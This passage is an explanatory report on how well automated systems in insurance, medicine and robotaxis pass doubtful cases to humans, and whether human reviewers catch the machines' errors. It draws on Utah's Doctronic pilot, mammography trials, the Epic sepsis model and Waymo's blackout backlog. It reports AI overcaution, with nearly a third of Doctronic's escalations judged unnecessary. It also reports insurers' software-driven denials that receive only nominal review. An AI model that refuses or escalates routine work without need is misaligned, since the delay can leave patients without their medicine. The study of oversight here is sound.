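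The new rules add response times and extend reporting to more types of insurance, but insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals. Without that number, readers can't calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates from the required figures alone. An insurer that reports 0% of appeals approved may have rejected every appeal or received none. If the share of Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed was still 11.5% in 2025, the error rate could be anywhere from 7.7% to 96.2%.

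Neither set of figures separates denials by software from denials by people, so they can't measure escalation. Insurers also don't have to break them down by type of treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, is testing more detailed reporting for Medicare Advantage in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

### When a person only signs the denial

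An insurer can send every doubtful claim to a doctor and still have software effectively make the decision. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and doctors signed off on denying the mismatches in batches.

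At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Cigna replied that the software only matches codes and doesn't use AI, that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that the checks happen after treatment, so nobody is refused care. Patients may still have to pay the bill. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the practice to continue.

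A doctor can't read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so these denials shouldn't count as escalated cases in any measure of human judgement. But the speed doesn't show how many of them were wrong. Only a blind audit could establish that, and most may have been correct if the list of diagnoses was accurate.

In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They say the company used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide and that medical directors make the coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith go ahead.

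The lawsuit alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because about 90% of appealed denials were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial. Given these two figures, the error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 99.98%.

Lawmakers have responded by requiring insurers to send denials to a human. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must be competent to judge the clinical issues in the case. Any AI tool the insurer uses must take into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and can't rely solely on data about groups of patients. The law doesn't set a minimum review time, so an insurer's records could show full compliance even if the reviewer approved every recommendation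 within seconds.

Medicare has a similar rule in WISeR, a six-year trial that began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI and other technology to assess requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. CMS requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every request a company wants to reject. It can withhold payment from companies whose decisions are inaccurate, or remove them from the trial.

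If companies follow this rule, escalation recall for rejections is 100% by design. But this figure doesn't measure whether the clinician's review changes any decisions, which depends on how well people catch a machine's errors. The rule also doesn't require a clinician to check approvals, so a company could approve an unnecessary treatment without escalating the case.

Appeals may reveal even less about WISeR than about Medicare Advantage. A doctor whose request is rejected can appeal only after performing the treatment and submitting a claim, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. Many doctors won't risk providing expensive treatment without knowing whether Medicare will pay, so they can't appeal.

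The first changes to the trial will also make approval rates harder to interpret. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026), an update from one of the companies, announced that providers with an average approval rate of at least 80% could skip these checks for a year. Suppose 600 of 1,000 requests came from providers with a 90% approval rate and 400 from providers with a 50% rate. The overall rate would fall from 74% to 50% once the first group was exempt, even if the software and the clinicians decided every remaining request as before.

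The trial's future is uncertain. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that Congress could vote to overturn the notice that set up the trial. A Senate resolution to overturn it was pending in July, according to HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* (2026). The digital rights group EFF has sued for records about the companies' AI systems.

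## What does clinical decision support show?

Clinical decision support is software that helps doctors and nurses diagnose, prescribe or monitor. Most of it only advises, but some programs now settle routine cases and pass the rest to a clinician. Medicine has some of the best evidence on missed exceptions, because clinicians often check the cases a program would have handled alone and a missed disease tends to become apparent later.

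### How Utah's prescription pilot works

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. A licensed clinician normally has to authorise a renewal, so the state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the company for a year.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how Doctronic's software handles prescription renewals. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change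 a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Doctronic's system has to escalate if the pharmacy record shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's information conflicts, or if the case falls outside its guidelines. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it back. Escalated patients go to a doctor at Doctronic's own telehealth service, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

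Some requests end without a renewal or an escalation. If the software can't confirm who the patient is or read the label, it gives them an email address for technical support. A patient who gives up at that point may run out of medicine, so the state would need to count these requests separately.

### Precision and recall in the first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot, when a physician checked every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the fullest account of the figures. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician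 then reviewed the case. The first or second physician accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

Because physicians checked both groups, these percentages are enough to estimate recall. In the table, a renewal counts as a missed exception if the physicians did not accept it.

| Per 100 requests | First physician only | After the second physician |
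|---|---|---|
| Rightly escalated | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Unnecessarily escalated | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Missed exceptions | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Rightly recommended for renewal | 65.5 | 69.8 |
| Precision | 69% | 69% |
| Recall | 75% | 90% |

Escalating 28% of requests at random would have caught only 28% of the exceptions, so the system was clearly picking out cases that worried physicians, but it is harder to say how well it did so.

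The second reading could only raise agreement, because a second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. If a second physician had also read the 65.5 renewals that the first accepted and had questioned 5% of them, there would be about 3.3 more disputed renewals. If every renewal that either physician questioned counted as an exception, recall would then be 66%.

The 90% figure also mixes a lenient standard with a strict one. Second physicians accepted about two thirds of the renewals that the first had questioned, but the published figures describe no second reading of the escalated cases. If second physicians had judged those cases equally leniently, only 6.4 of the 19.3 "appropriate" escalations would still count as exceptions, recall would drop back to 75%, and precision would fall to 23%. They would probably have been less lenient, since both the software and a physician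 had already seen a problem in these cases. But a fair estimate of recall needs the same standard for both groups.

But the physicians' doubts overlapped more than chance would predict. If each physician had questioned a random 9% of renewals, the second would have accepted 91% of the disputed ones, and overall acceptance would have been about 99%. In fact, the second physician also had doubts about roughly a third of the disputed renewals. So some of the renewals the system recommended had a problem that two physicians noticed.

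It's also unclear which escalations the 69% covers. Fierce Healthcare ties it to "clinical escalations", while TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* apply it to all escalations. For example, 20 of the 28 escalations might have been clinical, and the other eight might have had a different cause, such as a mismatch in the pharmacy record. Precision would then range from 49% if none of those eight needed a physician to 78% if all did, and recall on the first reading would range from 68% to 77%.

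The press accounts give percentages but not the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The agreement's first phase covers 250 patients, and the pilot was still in that phase after seven months, so the results may describe 250 patients or fewer. Medical Economics (2026) describes a much larger first phase, with reviews of the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. If there were 250 requests, the 95% confidence intervals would be 57% to 78% for precision, 63% to 84% for recall on the first reading, and 80% to 96% for recall after the second.

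### What neither the software nor the physician could see

The physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI didn't ask about something, or the patient forgot to mention it, the physicians might not have known about it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full health record may contain but a pharmacy record lacks, such as recent kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a pregnancy, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant. Suppose a specialist stopped a patient's blood pressure tablets last month, but the pharmacy database still shows an active prescription. If the patient doesn't mention the change, the software recommends a renewal, the physician agrees, and the case counts as a success. To find such errors, Utah would have to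 obtain full records for a random sample of renewals, including those that everyone accepted.

The memo responds that ordinary renewals often rest on no more information than this. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. This argument relies on the comparison definition, because it assumes that sending the case to a clinician would not have helped if an ordinary clinician would have renewed the prescription on the same facts.

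But the memo also concedes that changes over time matter most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor has other evidence, such as an in-person conversation or a physical examination. As a compromise, it recommends requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and to record the reason if they decline both.

One of the memo's reasons for not going further is that the list of about 190 drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memo also proposes blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and current laboratory results for patients on certain blood thinners, and both kinds of drug are on the list. This suggests that the exclusions did not keep out all cases where a missing test result could matter.

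The memo also proposes stricter triggers. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke caused by bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations. It would have to refer the patient to a physician if any answer was yes. The state would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and the system could no longer renew short courses of steroids by itself.

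These rules require escalation in some cases that were previously left to the system's judgement. They should reduce serious misses, but they also make later figures hard to compare with those from the first five months. The escalation rate and recall could both rise without any change in how well the system judges the remaining cases.

### From full review to sampling

Utah plans to reduce physician review in three phases. Under the agreement, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

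Fierce Healthcare instead describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases. If 1,000 requests produce 720 renewals and 3% of those are missed exceptions, there are about 22 to find. Physicians could find them all by reviewing every renewal, while a 10% sample would contain about two. In both versions, the patient may already have the medicine by the time anyone notices a miss.

The agreement lists the measures Doctronic must report, including how often physicians agree with the system's approvals and with its denials. Calculating precision and recall needs these figures, and few operators elsewhere have to report both. But the agreement sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase. A first phase of 250 requests would produce about 180 renewals. If Utah wanted to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of renewals were missed exceptions, finding five among those 180 would not be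 strong enough evidence, but finding 12 among 400 would be.

In the final phase, sampling could track common errors but would be slow to find rare ones. Suppose the system makes 2,000 renewals a month, physicians check a random 5%, and one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous. A month's sample has about a 10% chance of including a dangerous renewal, and a whole year's samples have about a 70% chance. Checking a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs, and weighting the results to account for this, would find rare errors sooner.

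Two other checks cover every case. A language model reviews all conversations, though it may overlook the same things as the system it is checking. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a physician. When they are right to do so, they have caught an exception the AI missed before the patient takes the drug. How often they send renewals back also depends on how busy they are and what they know about the patient, so that rate can't replace a random sample.

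### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. They also objected to learning about the agreement only after the system was in use.

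The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. This is a good answer to the worry about patients in the first phase, but it doesn't settle whether the system will be safe once physicians stop checking renewals beforehand, which the pilot is meant to find out.

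In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued that agreement between the AI and physicians does not alone prove safety. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses clinically significant problems. Until that evidence exists, it opposes any move to renewals without a physician's prior approval. The objection is strong because all the published agreement figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, who worked from the AI's interviews.

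About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and physicians as posing from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. But physicians were checking every renewal, so the absence of reported serious harm reflects the software and the physicians together and doesn't show what the software would have done alone.

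*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that State of Utah officials prepared for the Board, claims that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Testing that properly requires two physicians to read the same random cases independently. The published results describe second readings only for disputed renewals, and in most of those, the second physician disagreed with the first. The slides also say that a third party has begun an independent evaluation, which will be most useful if the evaluators read a random sample of the accepted renewals without seeing the AI's recommendation.

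The state accepts unnecessary escalations for now, and its policy office wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget. That is reasonable at the start, but overcaution adds labour costs and can also harm patients, because a patient who has to wait for a physician may stop taking the drug. The policy memo cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Only some of those deaths involve difficulty getting a renewal, so the figure can't be used as an estimate of the deaths that automating renewals would prevent.

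The outcome will matter beyond one company. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 the state's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI. In its slides, the state asks the Board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

### Skin lesions discharged by software

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, has more autonomy than the system in Utah's first phase. It analyzes magnified photographs of skin lesions from patients whose doctors suspect cancer. In some National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, it can discharge a patient whose lesion it labels benign without a dermatologist reviewing the case. A missed exception in this setting is a cancer that DERM labels benign.

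*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology for skin lesion assessment* (Thomas et al., 2023) reports on 14,500 cases at two NHS hospital trusts. Between 15% and 31% of cases were eligible for discharge. Some of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics, so independent confirmation is important.

Verification bias is a problem here too, because surgeons rarely remove harmless-looking lesions for a pathologist to examine. The diagnosis for those lesions is usually a dermatologist's opinion, sometimes based on the same photographs the software used. A melanoma that looks benign to both the software and the dermatologist would count as a correct discharge unless the patient came back or someone later searched the cancer records.

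Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London said in 2025 that the software was 99.9% accurate at ruling out melanoma. This figure describes only the discharged lesions, so, like elusion, it depends heavily on how common melanoma is. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 lesions are melanomas and 300 lesions are discharged. Choosing those 300 at random would be 98% accurate, because about six of them would be melanomas. At 99.9% accuracy, the software would miss 0.3 melanomas per 1,000 lesions, for a recall of 98.5%. If only one in 1,000 lesions were a melanoma, the same 99.9% would mean a recall of 70%.

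In May 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended using DERM for three years on condition that hospitals collect more evidence. One gap it identified was the small amount of data on people with black or brown skin. To measure the miss rate in that group, hospitals would need to follow up enough discharged patients with darker skin, regardless of how the software had assessed them.

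### Mammograms marked as normal

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which makes breast screening a good place to test a program that sorts scans. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women. Radiologists used AI support for 260,739 of them.

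The software marked more than half of all scans as normal. It also had a "safety net", an alert that prompted radiologists to look again if they judged a scan unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists still read every scan, so the software did not close any case by itself.

The safety net raised 3,959 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 women were found to have cancer. About one alert in 19 led to a diagnosis. That precision is low, but the alerts may still be worthwhile because a second look takes little time and a missed cancer is so harmful. The other radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway, so the number of extra cancers detected may be lower than 204.

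Radiologists found 20 cancers in scans that the software had marked as normal. With AI support, they detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 1,750 in total, so roughly one in 90 was in a scan marked normal. That suggests a recall of nearly 99%, but this is an upper limit because the 20 do not include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Radiologists could see the "normal" label and may have looked less carefully at those scans. Any cancers they missed would be diagnosed only later, and the study did not yet have those diagnoses.

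Overall, radiologists with AI support found 17.6% more cancers than those without it and did not call more women back for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups could have differed in ways the researchers' statistical adjustments didn't account for.

### Cancers found between screenings

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, included data on later diagnoses, which PRAIM lacked. Its software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Escalation in MASAI therefore meant adding a second radiologist, and doing so only for scans that scored 10 cut the reading workload by 44%.

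*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. This count provides a check on missed cancers that doesn't depend on the software or on the radiologists who read the original scan.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
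|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The trial was designed to show that interval cancers would not become much more common with the software, and it succeeded. They were 12% less common, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

AI-supported reading raised measured recall from 73.8% to 80.5%, mainly by finding more cancers at screening and only slightly by reducing known misses. It found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, which appear between screenings. If all 76 would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably slower-growing. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for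 some that would never have caused harm.

Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of missed cancers. Some grow so quickly that nobody could have seen them on the original scan, while some slow cancers that the reader overlooked won't appear until the next screening or later. Randomisation makes the comparison fair because both problems affect the two groups alike, but the 82 interval cancers can't all be attributed to reading errors.

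The totals also measure the whole screening process, including the radiologists. To judge the escalation rule itself, researchers would need to know how many of the 82 women had a scan that only one radiologist read, and whether a second reader would have spotted the cancer. A blind review of those scans, mixed with scans from women who stayed healthy, could answer the second question.

### The sepsis alert that missed cases and raised too many alarms

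The Epic Sepsis Model, an older alert system from the medical records company Epic, scored hospital patients on their risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, although there was little independent evidence about its accuracy.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records showed who developed sepsis whether or not the model had raised an alert, so the researchers could count missed cases directly.

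| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model identified only 33% of sepsis cases (its recall), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of its alerts were correct (its precision). Changing the alert threshold could not have reduced both missed cases and false alarms, because the model ranked patients poorly. Given one random patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's figures.

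Many of the correct alerts may not have helped either. Only 183 of them, about one in 38 of all alerts, were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. By the comparison definition, these are the cases where an alert had the clearest chance of improving on what the doctors were already doing.

Epic disputed the findings but later revised the model and, in 2022, recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. In doing so, Epic acknowledged that the model's performance can vary between hospitals because their patients, treatment habits and records differ. Local testing can reveal this problem before launch.

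The Epic model was also weak at detecting sepsis early. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested it at Michigan Medicine using only the scores available at different points in a patient's stay. With scores from the entire stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection, it fell to 53%, barely better than chance. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. An evaluation that counts an alert as a success regardless of when it arrives would credit the model for cases that doctors had found first.

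## Do people catch the errors in the cases sent to them?

A correct escalation still ends in a wrong decision if the person who receives the case makes a mistake. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the assistant answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport safety investigator, says that there was no crash and that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

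Escalation recall and precision would both count this case as a success, because it needed a person and the software sent it to one. The cost rule allows for reviewers' mistakes by lowering the threshold, but the operator has to find out how often reviewers make them.

### Adding the reviewers' errors to the system's

Suppose the system would get all 100 of the online shop's exceptions wrong. It escalates 60 of them, along with 90 requests it would get right. Staff see the system's proposed decision for each escalated request. They correct 70% of the wrong proposals and mistakenly change 10% of the right ones.

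| Source of error | Wrong decisions per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Exceptions that the system kept | 40 |
| Escalated exceptions that staff didn't correct | 18 |
| Right proposals that staff changed | 9 |
| Total | 67 |

As a formula:

overall error = share of exceptions × (1 − recall × correction rate) + share of unnecessary escalations × rate of new errors

Without review, 100 decisions would be wrong. Perfect reviewers would reduce that to 40. The share of exceptions that end in the right decision is recall times the correction rate, here 60% × 70%, or 42%. If the shop raised recall to 80% by escalating many more requests, and its busier staff then corrected only half of the wrong proposals they reviewed, that share would fall to 40%.

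Reviewers can have high overall accuracy but a low correction rate. The shop's staff decide 123 of the 150 escalated requests correctly, or 82%, but a clerk who approved every proposal without reading it would score 60%. Measuring the system and the staff separately can therefore miss a joint failure. In an interview with Michigan Law, the law professor Nicholson Price makes the same point about medicine and says he wants hospitals to monitor how well humans and AI perform together over time.

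### How clinicians respond when a model abstains

Calculations of combined error often assume that people decide an escalated case as well as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine case files, drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. Each disease has its own standard treatment, so every file called for three decisions.

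All the clinicians decided their first three cases without AI. For the other six cases, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a model's prediction for every disease. The other 134 saw most of the predictions, but where the model was likely to mislead them, they saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could choose which predictions to withhold far better than a real system could. Only about one in ten of the withheld predictions was right.

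The table covers only the decisions on which the model was mostly wrong. The rates of missed treatments and missed diagnoses are percentages of the patients who had the disease, and the rate of unneeded treatments is a percentage of those who didn't.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
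| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their level without AI, but it did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments when the model abstained than when there was no model.

That increase is statistically significant, but the increase in missed diagnoses isn't. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome chosen in advance, hardly differed (63% without AI and 62% with abstention). Participants always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the change. The study gives good reason to doubt that people treat an abstention as neutral, but the size of the harm remains uncertain.

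Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the model abstained on a disease, clinicians took this as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Everyone in that group had to confirm before starting that an abstention didn't mean the disease was absent, so if this explanation is right, one line of instructions isn't enough. Another possibility is that the visible predictions drew the clinicians' attention, since someone who has just seen a high score for heart failure may not look as hard for pneumonia.

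An abstention can be informative about a case, depending on when the system abstains. If a model abstains on pneumonia mainly when the X-ray is blurred, the abstention is weak evidence about whether the patient is ill. If it abstains mainly on early pneumonia, the patient is more likely to be ill, and a clinician would be wrong to feel reassured. Fraud investigators might make the opposite mistake and treat every escalated claim as suspicious. An operator can check how past escalations of each kind turned out and tell reviewers.

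Training might also help. Clinicians who had never used decision-support software missed treatments at a rate 13 percentage points higher with abstention than without AI. Among those who had used it, the rate was two points higher. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference formally. An earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, which Jabbour and colleagues cite, found that deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. The system in that experiment withheld either the whole prediction or nothing, so the problem may be worse when a system hands over only part of a case. There is little other evidence on this. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied when a model should abstain, and much less how people react.

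### When the AI gives a wrong answer

Many escalated cases arrive with the system's proposed answer attached. The randomised study *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) examined whether physicians notice when such answers get worse. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They believed it was 96% accurate, but the researchers had set it to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

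The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten, so the physicians accepted 42% of those errors. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) had found that this technique, called cognitive forcing, can reduce overreliance on AI, but it didn't help here. On the last ten recordings, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, ten recordings and widely varying scores, the gap could be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that answering first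 does harm.

The physicians' accuracy before seeing the AI's answer stayed about the same throughout, but once the AI began to fail, their final answers were worse than their first ones. Some physicians had changed correct answers to wrong ones. The physicians also became less confident in their first answers before their trust in the AI fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

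The laboratory task left out much of a physician's work. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. Eighteen of them were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The AI's accuracy also collapsed unusually fast. For the last ten recordings, the researchers mismatched each sound and its picture as an extra warning sign, so they can't separate its effect from that of the wrong answers. A real fault may develop more slowly and be harder to spot, and real reviewers are often tired or short of time. On the other hand, a hospital would have other chances to discover an AI that was always wrong.

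### When review does help

Even in this experiment, the physicians caught many errors. Once the AI began to fail, they did better than the AI alone, and on the last ten recordings they rejected 58% of its wrong answers. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the human and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or they should at least match the human alone. When the AI's accuracy was 90%, the physicians' accuracy was 81%, so they failed the first standard. When the AI's accuracy was 60% or lower, they met the first standard but failed the second.

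People often benefit from an AI that works. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, predictions that were mostly right raised the accuracy of treatment decisions from 76% to between 81% and 83%. HealthDay's *AI-Enabled Stethoscope Detects More Valvular Heart Disease Cases* (2026) describes a study of 357 primary care patients in which an AI stethoscope raised the share of valve disease detected from 46.2% to 92.3%. These percentages match 6/13 and 12/13, so the number of patients with the disease was probably small. The study didn't test whether people can correct the AI when it is wrong.

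Better evidence on whether people correct errors comes from systems in use. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, about 90% of staff decisions to overrule the claims software were justified. In German breast screening, alerts that prompted radiologists to look again at a scan led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Those radiologists had an alert about a particular scan, whereas the physicians in the heart-sound experiment had only the recording and an assurance that the AI was nearly always right. These studies are too different to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that giving reviewers a specific reason for doubt works better than asking them to stay alert.

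### What happens when the team is nearly full

Reviewers also need time. Suppose a system receives 100 cases an hour, and one reviewer handles the escalated ones. Each takes three minutes on average, so the reviewer can finish 20 an hour. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from escalation to decision:

average time in hours = 1 / (cases the reviewer can finish per hour − cases escalated per hour)

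| Escalation rate | Share of reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 16% | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 18% | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19% | 95% | 1 hour |
| 21% | more than 100% | keeps growing |

Raising the escalation rate from 18% to 19% adds one case an hour but doubles the time to a decision. At 21%, the backlog grows by about one case an hour while that rate lasts. A larger team copes better with cases that arrive close together, but it will also fall behind if cases arrive faster than it can finish them.

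The cost of a review includes the delay it causes. If the delay costs the shop $3 on top of $5 for labour, a review costs $8, and the threshold for a $20 mistake falls from 75% to 60%. The system should then handle more of the doubtful cases itself, although it will miss more exceptions. Staff can also clear a backlog by spending less time on each case, but this replaces delays with errors. If they spend too little time, the review becomes nominal, and health insurers have faced lawsuits over reviews of this kind.

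### The San Francisco blackout

The queueing formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but a single event can make many cases doubtful at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

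City officials held a hearing on the failure in March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reported that, according to Waymo's data, just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and there were 1,593 stoppages there. That is about two stoppages per car. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure evidently counts stoppages, not cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

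Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That may be enough when requests are rare and spread out. But if 800 cars in one city needed help at once and each answer took a minute, 70 assistants would need more than 11 minutes to reach the last car, even if they handled no requests from other cities.

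Answering requests in the order they arrive may not be the best way to clear such a backlog. In an analysis, Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. Waymo told the hearing that it had since set up a way to rank problems by priority.

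The company also changed when its cars ask for help. It can now alert the whole fleet to a regional power outage, so that cars cross junctions with dark traffic lights without contacting an assistant. If assistants almost always confirmed what the car was about to do, most of the requests were unnecessary and dropping them does little harm, but if they often said no, the change replaces delays with errors. Outsiders can't tell which is true. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven self-driving companies it questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars.

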